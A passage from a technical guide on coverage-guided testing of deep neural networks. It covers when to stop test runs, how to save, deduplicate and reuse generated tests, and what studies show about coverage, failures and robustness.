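| 10,000 | 100% | 43% | 71% | 98% | 1,606 |

At 2,000 tests, the log also contains the line "Test requirements are all satisfied", which Berthier and colleagues repeat as a finding. However, 16 of the 21 step-wise targets and 14 of the 21 boundary targets were still uncovered, and later tests covered more of both. Berthier and colleagues describe the run as using TestRNN's genetic algorithm, which aims at particular uncovered targets, but their command selects random mutation. The message may therefore reflect an empty list of targets. A tester should rely on the percentages and use `--Mutation genetic` to get the targeted search.

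Someone who watched only neuron coverage would have stopped after the first batch. Temporal coverage slowed down later, gaining about 24 patterns in the second thousand tests but only about 22 in the next 8,000. The number of adversarial examples did not level off. Between 15% and 18% of the tests were adversarial at every point in the table, so the total mainly reflects how long the run lasted.

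The final log also shows 51 "unique" adversarial examples, which Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* as adversarial examples made from distinct seed inputs. So 51 seeds led to failures, with an average of 31 each. This clustering is unsurprising because TestRNN prioritizes mutating inputs that have already caused errors.

The unique count is also limited because it can't exceed the number of seeds. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, on a network that predicts a property of molecules, two search methods started from 200 seeds and found failures from 190 and 194 of them. Both results were so close to the maximum that they reveal very little about which method is better. Counting each combination of seed and wrong label raises the maximum to nine per seed in a ten-class task. Lee and colleagues used this count for Adapt,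 but it still doesn't show whether two failures have the same cause.

Four TestRNN options described in *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) have different names in the 2021 command: `--threshold_CC` became `--threshold_SC`, `--threshold_GC` became `--threshold_BC`, `--symbols_SQ` became `--symbols_TC`, and `--output` became `--outputs`. The paper's example sets the first threshold to 6, but the newer version expects a number between 0 and 1, so copying the old value would probably make every step-wise target unreachable.

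### Stopping at a coverage level

A tester can set a coverage level as the goal instead of a number of tests. This works only if the level is reachable and the criterion has a maximum, which NLC does not. It also makes it harder to compare two networks, because one may need many more tests than the other to reach the same level.

Huang and colleagues compared pairs of networks this way, ending each run at a fixed level of temporal coverage. For two networks that classify film reviews, the level was 75%:

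| | Tests needed | Share adversarial | Seeds with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 5,841 | 3.9% | 138 |
| Network 2 | 1,575 | 4.7% | 68 |

Huang and colleagues recommend the network with the lower numbers in the last two columns, but here neither network is lower in both. Network 1 has the lower failure rate but twice as many failing seeds, and it also had 3.7 times as many tests. The last column would be easier to interpret if both networks had the same number of tests.

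### Estimating what a run has not yet found

Software fuzzing has a more principled way to judge whether a run is worth continuing. It borrows the Good–Turing estimate from statistics, which ecologists use to judge how likely they are to come across a new species. After n tests, let f₁ be the number of behaviours that exactly one test has shown. Then

chance that the next test shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n

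To see why, suppose that each test shows one behaviour and that a given behaviour has probability p. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the next test shows something new is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all behaviours. The expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is the sum of np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. Intuitively, if many behaviours were rare enough to turn up only once, there are probably others like them that haven't turned up yet.

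Temporal coverage suits this estimate because every input produces exactly one pattern. Suppose 2,000 tests have produced 216 patterns, 20 of them only once. The estimate is 20/2,000, or 1%, so the next 100 tests should produce about one new pattern. If three patterns have appeared only once after 10,000 tests, the estimate is 0.03%, or one new pattern in about 3,300 tests. Running that many tests would take a few minutes at more than 1,000 tests a minute, as in the TestRNN example, but more than two days with a solver that needs a minute per test.

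For neuron coverage, the formula needs a small change because one image activates thousands of neurons. The tester can instead count the tests that activated at least one neuron no other test activated, and divide that count by n.

The estimate assumes that the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but in an adaptive search they are not independent and the distribution changes. Suppose a mutant shows a rare pattern and joins the queue, and 20 of its own mutants then show the same pattern. The pattern no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate falls, although these tests give no information about other rare patterns. The true chance of a discovery may have risen, because mutating the new queue entry may produce further patterns that were previously out of reach.

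DeepConcolic fits the assumption even less well. It picks each target because no test has covered it, so the number of behaviours seen once depends mostly on how the tool chooses its targets.

The estimate is better justified for an unguided run that makes every test the same way, by picking one of the original seeds at random and mutating it once. Even then, it applies only to inputs that this procedure can produce, which excludes inputs that take several mutations to reach and new inputs from the real world.

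### A procedure for choosing the limit

A good first step is a pilot run of a few minutes to measure the time per iteration and the share of failed attempts. It can also reveal the problems seen in the activity runs: a goal nearly met at the start, a solver that keeps failing on the same input, or too few candidates. If any of these appears, changing the criterion or adding seeds will help more than raising the limit.

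**Set the budget in time.** The iteration limit can then be a number too high to reach. On Linux, the command `timeout` stops a program after a set period. This script gives DeepConcolic five half-hour runs on the activity data:

```
for r in 1 2 3 4 5; do
  timeout 30m python3 -m deepconcolic.main \
    --rng-seed $r --outputs outs/har-$r --max-iterations 1000000 \
    --criterion bfc --bn-abstr outs/har-dense/bn.pkl \
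    --norm l0 --init 100 --filters LOF --save-all-tests \
    --model saved_models/har_dense.h5 --dataset OpenML:har
done
```

A tool that writes its results only at the end would lose them if `timeout` stopped it. Before a longer run, a trial with a one-minute limit can show whether this happens.

**It helps to repeat the run with different random-number seeds.** The script sets the seed with `--rng-seed`, which also changes the inputs that DeepConcolic starts from. Huang and colleagues averaged five runs for their main comparison of search methods. The spread matters as much as the average, because a single run can get stuck or do unusually well by chance.

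A plot of coverage and distinct failures against time helps in deciding when to stop. The total number of failures can keep rising for as long as the tool runs, so it is no use here.

**It is best to choose a stopping rule before looking at the curves.** A reasonable rule is to stop when doubling the running time adds less than 5% to both coverage and distinct failures in most runs. The 5% is arbitrary, and testers with more at stake should use a lower figure. Doubling is safer than waiting for a fixed number of unsuccessful attempts, because progress often comes in jumps. In Berthier and colleagues' run for feature-dependence coverage on clothing images, the first four attempts failed and the fifth raised the score by almost five percentage points.

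A plateau may also reflect the limits of the search method, not just those of the network. In two experiments on digit classification, Huang and colleagues' genetic algorithm reached 100% boundary coverage, while random mutation reached only 57%, after 10,000 tests from 200 seeds in one and 100,000 tests from 100 seeds in the other. Someone using only random mutation could have mistaken 57% for a firm ceiling. TestRNN is designed to switch from random search to the genetic algorithm when coverage plateaus. Trying a second search method before stopping is good practice with any tool.

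**A fair comparison gives the guided and unguided runs the same amount of time.** Equal iterations are not enough, because a guided run spends part of each iteration measuring coverage. This could matter a lot for DeepHunter, whose best guided run found 2,096 errors in 2,000 iterations, against 390 for the unguided run. In the implementations that Yuan and colleagues examined, measuring coverage took over 80% of the testing time. If that were true of DeepHunter, and if its unguided mode skipped the measurement, the unguided run could do five times as many iterations in the same time. At a constant rate it would find about 1,950 errors, which would close most of the gap. This is only a possibility, because Xie and colleagues don't report the time each mode took, though they could have checked it in minutes.

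Comparing methods on equal numbers of tests can be just as misleading. Huang and colleagues ran 10,000 tests with each method on the digit classifier, and found failures from 18 seeds with random mutation and 32 with the genetic algorithm. But for each test, the genetic algorithm breeds a population of mutants over several rounds and returns only the best one. With ten parents, ten offspring each and 20 rounds, a single test could take 2,000 mutants. Random mutation might have found more failing seeds than the genetic algorithm if both had run the network the same number of times.

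The guided and unguided runs should use the same seed inputs, mutations and oracle. With five runs of each, the tester can check whether every guided run beat every unguided one. If guidance made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 252. If the two sets of results overlap heavily, the tester has no good evidence that measuring coverage was worth the time it took.

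## Saving the generated tests and using them again

A coverage score applies to one version of one network, but the inputs from a run can stay useful much longer. A tester can rerun them after updating the network, use them to compare the network with a compressed copy, start a longer search from them or add them to the training data. Several tools discard some of the information required for these uses, so it is best to decide what to keep before starting a run.

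### What each tool leaves behind

| Tool | Passing tests | Failures | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic | only with `--save-all-tests` | in the `--outputs` directory | a text report, such as `NC_L0_report.txt` |
| DeepConcolic with `--fuzzing` | mutated inputs in `mutants` | `advs` | `adv.list`, with commands for checking the failures |
| DeepHunter | `queue`, if they added coverage | `crashes` | none documented |
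| TestRNN | none documented | `adv_output` | `record.txt`, a copy of the log |
| MindSpore Armour | in memory | in memory, in the same list | label, prediction and mutation method for each input |

For the smartphone activity data, DeepConcolic writes all the tests to one file, `new_inputs.csv`. Because a list of 561 measurements is hard to judge by eye, Berthier and colleagues supply a script, `utils.harviz`, that plots the tests against the training data.

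MindSpore Armour's `Fuzzer` writes nothing to disk, so its results vanish when Python exits. These lines save them:

```
import numpy as np
np.savez_compressed('run1.npz',
    samples=np.stack(samples), labels=np.stack(gt_labels),
    preds=np.stack(preds), methods=np.array(strategies, dtype=str))
```

MindSpore's code returns the name of the last mutation method but doesn't return its settings or identify the seed, so the saved file lacks both. A tester who needs either has to edit the function `_metamorphic_mutate`, which has access to both. If all 20 mutants of a seed fail the pixel check, the function returns the unchanged seed with the method `None`. These duplicates distort the reported accuracy, so the tester should remove them first.

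### What disappears with the passing tests

In the neuron coverage run with L0 distance, DeepConcolic generated 92 tests, four of them adversarial. By default it would have saved only those four, and the files alone wouldn't show whether four tests out of 92 had failed or four out of four. The report may record the total, but it wouldn't contain the other 88 inputs.

Most of the coverage record also comes from those 88 inputs. The run raised neuron coverage from 36.49% to 56.94%, and nobody could check that increase from four images. With all the tests on disk, the tester can recalculate the score, try a different threshold or apply a new criterion without searching again.

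Even DeepHunter's two folders don't give a failure rate, because the tool discards passing mutants that add no coverage. This also biases the passing tests in `queue` toward unusual inputs. The simplest remedy is to add code that counts the mutants tested and logs the total at the end of the run.

### What to record with each input

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Original seed | shows which failures are variants of the same input |
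| Change applied, with its settings | "rotation by 12 degrees" is reproducible, "rotation" is not |
| Distance from the original seed | reveals changes that built up over several generations |
| Expected label and network's answer | define the failure |
| Model version | a failure belongs to one set of weights |
| Full command and tool version | options and defaults change between releases |
| Random seed | allows an approximate repeat of the run |

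A checksum, such as the output of `sha256sum my_model.h5`, is a better record of the model version than a file name, because people overwrite files and the checksum changes whenever the file does. It also helps to store the network's confidence in every label and the verdict of anyone who has checked whether the input is valid.

Saving a test image in the wrong file format can make the failure it triggered disappear. Most networks read pixels as decimal numbers, but an ordinary PNG stores 256 levels per colour, so saving an image can shift each pixel by up to half a level. That may be enough to change the network's answer when the decision was close, as in the disagreements TensorFuzz found between a network and its 16-bit copy. JPEG compression changes images much more. NumPy's format keeps the exact values, and PNG copies are fine for viewing. After saving, the tester should reload the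 files and confirm that the network still gives the recorded answers.

### Why a fixed random seed may not reproduce a run

DeepConcolic's `--rng-seed` fixes the tool's own random choices, but not what happens inside the constraint solver.

Generated tests can vary partly because a linear programme can have many equally good solutions. In Sun and colleagues' toy network, suppose the seed is (0.1, 0.05) and the target is the neuron that computes −2x₂. To activate it, x₂ has to fall by slightly more than 0.05. The solver minimizes only the largest change, so x₁ can take any value from 0.05 to 0.15 without affecting the result being minimized. An image has hundreds of pixels that can vary in this way. The solution returned can depend on the solver's version, its settings and the number of processor threads.

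Time limits can also make runs differ. The solver in Berthier and colleagues' example stops after ten minutes, so a problem it can solve on a fast computer may time out on a busy one. A single different result is enough to make two runs diverge, because the new test activates different neurons and changes which target DeepConcolic tries next.

`Fuzzer` has no option for a random seed. It uses Python's `random.choice`, so calling `random.seed(1)` before the run fixes the choice of seed inputs and methods. The noise methods may use NumPy, so it is sensible to call `np.random.seed(1)` too. With any tool, the saved inputs are the reliable record, and the command and random seed are mainly useful for tracing where they came from.

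### Removing duplicates

A search that finds one failure often goes on to find dozens of slight variations. Suppose a run on handwritten digits has saved these eight failures, all from images of a 4:

| File | Original seed | Network's answer | Change | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 9 | noise | 0.10 |
| b | 12 | 9 | noise | 0.10 |
| c | 12 | 9 | noise | 0.06 |
| d | 12 | 9 | rotation | 15° |
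| e | 12 | 7 | noise | 0.12 |
| f | 31 | 9 | noise | 0.08 |
| g | 31 | 9 | noise | 0.09 |
| h | 31 | 9 | noise | 0.20 |

Files a and b have the same checksum, so one of them can go. The tester then groups the rest by seed, wrong answer and type of change, and keeps the smallest change in each group, since a small change is the least likely to have altered what the image shows. File c replaces a, and f replaces g and h. Four failures remain: c, d, e and f. With the records in a table called `failures`, the Python library pandas can do this in one statement:

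```
kept = (failures.drop_duplicates('checksum')
                .sort_values('size')
                .drop_duplicates(['seed', 'answer', 'change']))
```

The discarded files should stay in storage, because a person may later reject the file that represents their group. The four groups may represent fewer than four faults, since files c and f show the same confusion of a noisy 4 with a 9 and may well have the same cause.

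According to TestRNN's log, only 51 (about 3%) of the 1,606 adversarial examples from its clothing run were unique.

### Choosing tests for people to label

The remaining set may still be too large for people to check. Guo and colleagues distinguish three purposes for a smaller set: estimating a network's performance, finding errors early, and choosing data for retraining. To estimate the share of failures that are real, the tester needs to take a random sample before removing duplicates, because choosing the most interesting cases would bias the estimate.

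To find errors early, the tester can rank inputs by how unsure the network is. DeepGini, a method from 2020, gives an input the score

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the network's confidences in each label. Confidences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 score 0.5, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 0.04. The weakness is that a confident mistake gets a low score. A tester whose budget allows 200 labels could spend 150 on the highest scores and 50 on inputs picked at random.

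Coverage can also be used to rank inputs. Suppose test A covers targets 1, 2 and 3, test B covers 1 and 2, and test C covers only 4. Ranking by total coverage gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by added coverage puts C second, because B covers nothing that A doesn't. Ranking by added coverage is more useful when only a few tests can be used, but Guo and colleagues conclude that coverage is generally worse at finding errors than uncertainty or surprise measures.

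*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes selecting tests for retraining by a measure called first-order loss (FOL). FOL estimates how much a small change to a test could raise the network's loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. A value near zero should mean that the test is already about as hard as any input near its seed. *RobOT* selects either equal numbers of tests from the two ends of the FOL range or equal numbers from each part of it. Retraining on these selections improved robustness by 30% to 85% more than retraining on DeepGini's selections, depending on which tools had generated the tests.

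Wang and colleagues' formula for L2 distance is questionable, however. It multiplies the allowed distance by the length of the gradient and does not account for how far the test has already moved from its seed. A test at the edge of the allowed region can therefore get a high value even if it cannot become harder without leaving that region. The selections worked well in the experiments, but perhaps not for the reason they give.

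### Testing an update or a compressed copy

Xie and colleagues suggest using DeepHunter's passing tests for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken anything that used to work. The tester runs the saved tests through the new version and looks for wrong answers. The old failures are worth running too, to see how many the update has fixed. Xie and colleagues' experiments don't try this out.

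The results of rerunning saved tests on an updated network need a baseline, because the search selected these inputs using the old network. Many are so close to its decision boundary that any retraining would change their labels. The tester can get a baseline by training the old design again on the old data with a different random seed. Suppose the update fixes 600 of 1,000 old failures and breaks 40 of 1,000 passing tests, while the retrained old design fixes 580 and breaks 35. The update itself has then contributed almost nothing beyond the effect of retraining.

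The old coverage score doesn't apply to a retrained network. Retraining can change what a neuron responds to, so a test that activated a rarely used neuron in the old version may activate only frequently used ones in the new version. The tester should recalculate coverage, with a new activation profile if the criterion needs one.

The tester can also run the saved tests on a quantized copy of the network. Cases where only the original is right should be counted separately from cases where only the copy is right, because a combined total doesn't show whether quantization made the network worse or just different. Agreement on saved tests is weak evidence that the two versions are equivalent. TensorFuzz found many disagreements between two versions that agreed on every ordinary test image. Saved tests are therefore a quick first check, and a search for inputs that cause disagreements should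 follow. Guo and colleagues name DeepEvolution and DiverGet as tools for this purpose.

Disagreements can also help find bad training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on clean MNIST digits and another on a copy in which they had labelled 30% of the 9s as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1, then searched the training set for the most similar images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. However, the method needs a network trained on clean data, which someone who suspects a problem with their labels may not have.

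### Starting the next run from saved tests

Passing tests make good seeds because they already reach behaviour that the first run took time to find. With DeepHunter, the tester can copy files from `queue` into the `-i` directory after checking that the network still classifies them correctly.

If the second run treats these altered images as originals, DeepHunter's limit of one geometric change per family would start again, so an image that the first run had rotated could then be sheared. A distance limit would also be measured from the altered image, so two runs with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 could move a pixel by 0.2, and five runs by 0.5. The tester should therefore measure every new failure against the original seed from the first run, which is possible only if the records include it.

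### Does retraining on saved tests help?

Saved tests can also be used to repair the network. Pei and colleagues labeled 100 DeepXplore inputs by majority vote of the networks, added them to the 60,000 MNIST training images, and trained three LeNets for five more epochs (passes through the data). Average accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than when they added the same number of random images or adversarial examples. This is surprisingly large for an addition of 0.17% to the training data. The improvement can't have been measured on the ordinary test set with fully trained networks, because those already scored at least 98.3% and could gain at most 1.7 percentage points.

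*DeepTest* (2017) reports that retraining on generated images cut the error of a network that steers a car by up to 46%. The experiment added artificial fog and rain to images from one set of driving data, retrained the network on a random 66% of the altered images together with the original training data, and tested it on the remaining altered images. The network's mean squared error fell from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog. On the unaltered versions of the test images, it fell only from 0.10 to 0.09.

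The 46% reduction is for rain. Fog and rain are useful additions to a car's training data, but this result provides little evidence about coverage, because the experiment applied the two effects directly to the images instead of using coverage to choose them.

In a broader comparison, Wang and colleagues generated tests for four image classifiers with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Adapt, and retrained each classifier on 1% to 10% of the tests. They measured accuracy on adversarial examples from two gradient attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which repeats a similar step several times. Robustness rose by an average of 48.36% with DeepXplore's tests, 31.18% with DLFuzz's and 53.39% with Adapt's. This is better evidence than most that the saved tests are useful, because the evaluation images and the training images came from different methods. On the three simpler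 datasets, however, retraining on attack examples often worked better than retraining on any of the tools' tests.

They also compared Adapt with their own fuzzer, FOL-Fuzz, which searches for wrong labels and for high or low FOL instead of coverage. After 20 minutes of generation, the results were:

| Dataset | FOL-Fuzz tests | Adapt tests | Robustness gain, FOL-Fuzz | Robustness gain, Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
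| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.02% | 54.38% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.03% | 27.24% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 39.99% | 34.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.36% | 20.54% |

The gain averaged 39.67% for FOL-Fuzz and 24.79% for Adapt over runs of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Almost two-thirds of the difference comes from Fashion-MNIST. FOL-Fuzz also follows gradients towards a wrong label, much as the attacks in the evaluation do, which probably gives it an advantage.

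*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) points out that such short runs produce few tests compared with the training data, for example 4,023 against CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The results may not hold for someone who adds the output of a run lasting several days.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared retraining on DeepHunter tests that raised coverage with retraining on tests that left it unchanged. Across four datasets and nine networks, they found no significant difference in the quality of the retrained networks. This gives testers no reason to retrain only on tests that raise coverage, though it doesn't prove that the two kinds of test are equally good.

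Vekariya and colleagues report the largest recent gain. Retraining on their fuzzer's failures raised accuracy on held-out fuzzed images by an average of 77.53 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on the original test sets by only 0.37 points on average and 2.35 at worst. The gains differed little between the seven coverage criteria, although the slowest, KMNC, took almost 25 times as long as the fastest. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) reports less consistent results. Retraining on selected adversarial inputs mostly raised accuracy on a random 10% of each generated dataset, but sometimes lowered it.

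### Why testing on the same generator's inputs overstates the gain

*DeepTest*, Vekariya and colleagues' study and *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* each took its evaluation images from the same generators as its training images. A network can do well on such images by learning to handle one particular fog effect, without getting any better at handling real fog.

A random split also puts failures from the same seed in both the training set and the held-out set. If each seed has led to ten failures and the tester holds out a random 34% of all the failures, nearly every held-out failure will have another from its seed in the training set. The network will then have been trained on almost the same image with the correct label. Even with only three failures per seed, the chance that a held-out failure has no other from its seed in the training set is about 12%.

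A simpler problem arises when the held-out set contains only failures. The original network gets them all wrong by definition, so its accuracy starts at 0% and any retrained network will probably look better. If Vekariya and colleagues' held-out images were all failures, the gain of 77.53 points means the retrained networks got about 78% of them right. That is a good result, but retraining without the new tests would also have fixed some, and only a control run could show how many.

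A network retrained on one generator's tests can still fail on another's. When Wang and colleagues retrained networks on attack examples and tested them on the coverage tools' inputs, robustness was 18.64% to 26.41% lower on average than on the attacks' own examples. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks classified only 14% to 19% of the tools' inputs correctly. Yang and colleagues found that training on gradient attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and that training on DeepHunter's tests did not repair the failures from the attacks. DeepHunter's failures remained even when they restricted it to the kinds of pixel change that attacks make, so the failures were not due only to its rotations and blurring, which the attacks can't produce.

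Retraining can also harm a network. Guo and colleagues count eight studies that retrain on the new inputs alone and eleven that mix them with the original data, which helps keep the network from forgetting what it had learned. They describe a 2024 paper by Yuan et al. (not the one that proposed NLC), which found that generators produce many redundant failures and that fine-tuning on them can make a network more fragile.

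A fairer test of retraining would take the following steps:

1. Divide the original seeds into two groups before generating anything, so that no seed has descendants in both the training and the evaluation set.
2. Mix the new tests from the first group with the original training data, and retrain.
3. Train two controls for the same number of epochs, one on the original data alone and one with an equal number of random mutations added.
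4. Compare all three networks on the ordinary test set, on tests from the second group of seeds, and on tests from a different generator.
5. Run the generators again on each retrained network, with the same settings and time limit. The saved tests show only whether the old failures are gone, and a new search may find just as many elsewhere.

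## Whether coverage guidance finds more failures

The case for these tools depends on coverage having something to do with failures. Researchers have tested three versions of that idea, which are easy to confuse:

- Of two test sets of the same size, the one with higher coverage contains more failures.
- A search that keeps coverage-raising mutants finds more failures than one that mutates without measuring coverage.
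- Networks with higher coverage are more robust, or become so after retraining on tests that raise coverage.

Each claim could be true without the others. A guided search might find more failures because it builds up changes over many generations, even if a finished test set's coverage were unrelated to the number of failures it contains.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of image classifiers from 2019 to 2022, and it gives little support to any of the three claims. In more recent experiments on language models, guided search had a modest benefit, but coverage may not be the reason.

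### Do test sets with higher coverage contain more failures?

Adding almost any new images to a test set raises coverage, including the adversarial examples that Ma and colleagues, among others, added to support their criteria. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, compared adversarial and ordinary images on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. A set of 5,000 ordinary test images scored 58.53% on KMNC. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised the score to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

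Their main experiment therefore compared only test sets of equal size. For each of nine networks, which classify images, steer cars or recognize spoken words, they built 500 sets of 1,000 inputs. Each set mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. This correlation is 1 if higher coverage always goes with more adversarial inputs, −1 if it always goes with fewer, and near 0 if there is no consistent relationship. They used several attacks on most networks, which gave 29 combinations of network and attack. Chen and colleagues call a correlation of at least 0.4 moderate.

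| Criterion | Combinations at 0.4 or above | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 0 of 29 | −0.86 | 0.34 |
| TKNC | 2 of 29 | −0.98 | 0.53 |
| KMNC | 1 of 29 | −0.99 | 0.58 |
| NBC | 3 of 29 | −0.67 | 0.79 |
| SNAC | 5 of 29 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood | 13 of 29 | −0.25 | 0.99 |
| Surprise coverage, distance ratio | 5 of 25 | −0.74 | 0.78 |

Counting only the inputs that the network got wrong gave nearly the same results, as did using sets of 100 or 500 inputs. In a smaller check on one network, sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54.

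The sign of the correlation can depend on how the images were altered. For one steering network, the correlation for NBC was 0.43 when the altered images had blocked patches and −0.67 when they had different lighting. A tester comparing two sets by their NBC scores would need to know which kind of change they contained, and could then probably count the altered images instead.

Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much better than the rest, with a correlation of at least 0.91 for a digit classifier under all four attacks, between 0.71 and 0.99 for the two steering networks, and 0.80 for the speech network. This is the best evidence that any coverage score correlates with failures, but two other results from the same experiments weaken it.

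The correlations depend on the maximum surprise value, which the tester has to choose. Chen and colleagues first set it to the largest value among all their tests. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising 10%, the digit classifier's correlations fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08, and the ResNet-20's fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. This is probably because many adversarial inputs were now above the limit and no longer counted, so sets with more of them filled fewer buckets. The limit is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, but Chen and colleagues found no guidance on where to set it.

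The other result comes from test sets containing only ordinary inputs, some of which the networks get wrong without any attack. None of the 61 combinations of network and criterion reached a correlation of 0.4, and 45 showed no significant correlation. Likelihood-based surprise coverage had a correlation of 0.12 on the digit classifier. This criterion seems to detect tampering with the inputs rather than errors by the network.

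Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary errors are too rare for the share of errors to differ much between sets. This is reasonable for the digit classifier, which is right 98.7% of the time, but less convincing for the two ImageNet networks, which get about a third of their images wrong. Even for those networks, a weak relationship would be hard to see, because the share of errors in random sets of 1,000 images has a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points.

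*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) had reached a similar conclusion from two datasets. According to Guo and colleagues, it found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. Li et al. attributed the apparent success of high-coverage tests to how the test generators search for adversarial inputs. A tool that searches for wrong answers and new coverage at the same time will find many of both, whether or not one leads to the other.

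Later results are mixed. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Wang et al. (not *RobOT*) in which surprise coverage indicated natural errors better than neuron-based criteria did. They also describe a 2025 paper by Zhou et al. that found some correlations between coverage and errors, but the correlations were not consistent across datasets, test set sizes or types of mutation.

### Does guided search beat unguided search?

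A fair comparison would change only whether the tool uses coverage to decide which mutants to keep. Few researchers have made one. In their survey, Guo and colleagues call the effect of coverage guidance "insufficiently explored". Of the studies they cover, 36 report how many failures a generator finds, or at what rate, but only eight examine that effect.

The best-known results in favour of coverage guidance are DeepHunter's fivefold advantage over its unguided mode and TensorFuzz's discovery of numerical errors that random search missed. In both cases, it is unclear whether the unguided search could mutate inputs it had already mutated. If it could not, the guided search's longer chains of changes might explain much of the difference.

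Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, took a different approach. They added a coverage goal to two gradient attacks, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that fools the network. The new objective to minimize was

attack's own objective + λ × Σ over layers D(activations in the layer, equal activations)

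D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when every neuron in the layer is equally active. Minimizing it pushes inactive neurons to activate, and λ sets how much this matters compared with fooling the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues made 2,095 test sets of 100 images for eight networks, varying λ, the attack settings and the layers that the extra term applied to. Coverage did rise: at a threshold of 0.2, the average gain was 17% of a network's original score. But the more weight they put on the extra term, the fewer images fooled the network:

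| λ | Average share of images that fooled the network |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

This is good evidence against adding a coverage goal to an attack, but weaker evidence against coverage-guided mutation. An attack already follows the gradient towards a wrong answer, so almost any second goal would interfere with it. DeepXplore's coverage term had a similar drawback. A mutation tool has no gradient to follow, so even crude guidance might help it.

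Harel-Canada and colleagues also calculated 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two were positive and strong (0.7 or above), and 33 were negative. The 0.7 cutoff excludes moderate positive correlations found on some networks. For ResNet56, five of the six correlations at thresholds above 0 were between 0.52 and 0.59. But for a small digit classifier attacked with projected gradient descent, two of the three were −0.52. A tester couldn't know in advance which pattern a new network would show.

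They measured two other properties of the test sets. For naturalness, they used two standard scores for generated images, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance. Only one of 64 correlations strongly supported the idea that higher coverage goes with more natural images, and 44 pointed the other way. For output bias, they used a measure of how evenly the network's answers are spread over C labels:

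evenness = −(Σ p log p) / log C

where each p is the share of answers that went to one label. Evenness is 1 if the network gives every label equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. With ten labels and answers split equally between just two, it is 0.30. Three of 64 correlations were strongly positive and 21 were negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that images of some classes activate more neurons than others, so pushing coverage up tends to push images towards those classes. A test set like that can contain many failures and still show only a few kinds of mistake.

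Yang and colleagues compared DeepHunter with two gradient attacks, projected gradient descent and the simpler fast gradient sign method. The attacks found more failures, which confirmed a 2020 result by Yan et al. that covered only projected gradient descent. An attack is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to find failures and has access to the network's weights. But DeepHunter and the attacks differ in much more than their use of coverage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage guidance.

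### Are networks with higher coverage more robust?

The largest study of this question is by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each one with three methods and retrained it separately on each method's adversarial examples, which gave 100 networks including the originals. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

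Dong and colleagues measured robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input can move before the network's label might change. They ran the standard test set through every network and correlated each network's coverage with its score, using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs. The correlation for neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, which means that, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was the less robust one in roughly 58% to 65% of pairs. The only positive correlation was a weak one for SNAC on CIFAR-10.

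The negative sign shouldn't worry a tester much. The test set was always the same, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, which ranged from small LeNets to a ResNet with 101 layers. A design that activates more of its neurons may be less robust for unrelated reasons. The four versions of each design also resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than four unrelated networks would. The experiment shows that a coverage score is a poor way to compare the robustness of different networks, but it can't show whether testing one network more thoroughly would help.

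Dong and colleagues' retraining results are closer to that question. For each retrained network, they compared how much the adversarial examples had added to the test set's coverage with how much retraining had improved robustness. They found no correlation for any criterion except TKNC on CIFAR-10, where it was negative. Retrained CIFAR-10 networks tended to gain more robustness if they kept more of the original network's accuracy. But attacks had generated all the new training images, so the experiment doesn't test whether images chosen for their coverage would have worked better.

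Yang and colleagues ran DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, and retrained the network in repeated rounds. They found that quality didn't improve steadily as the coverage of the training data rose. They also found that tests which raise coverage are no better for retraining than tests which don't. Together, these findings are the most direct evidence against a link between coverage and robustness.

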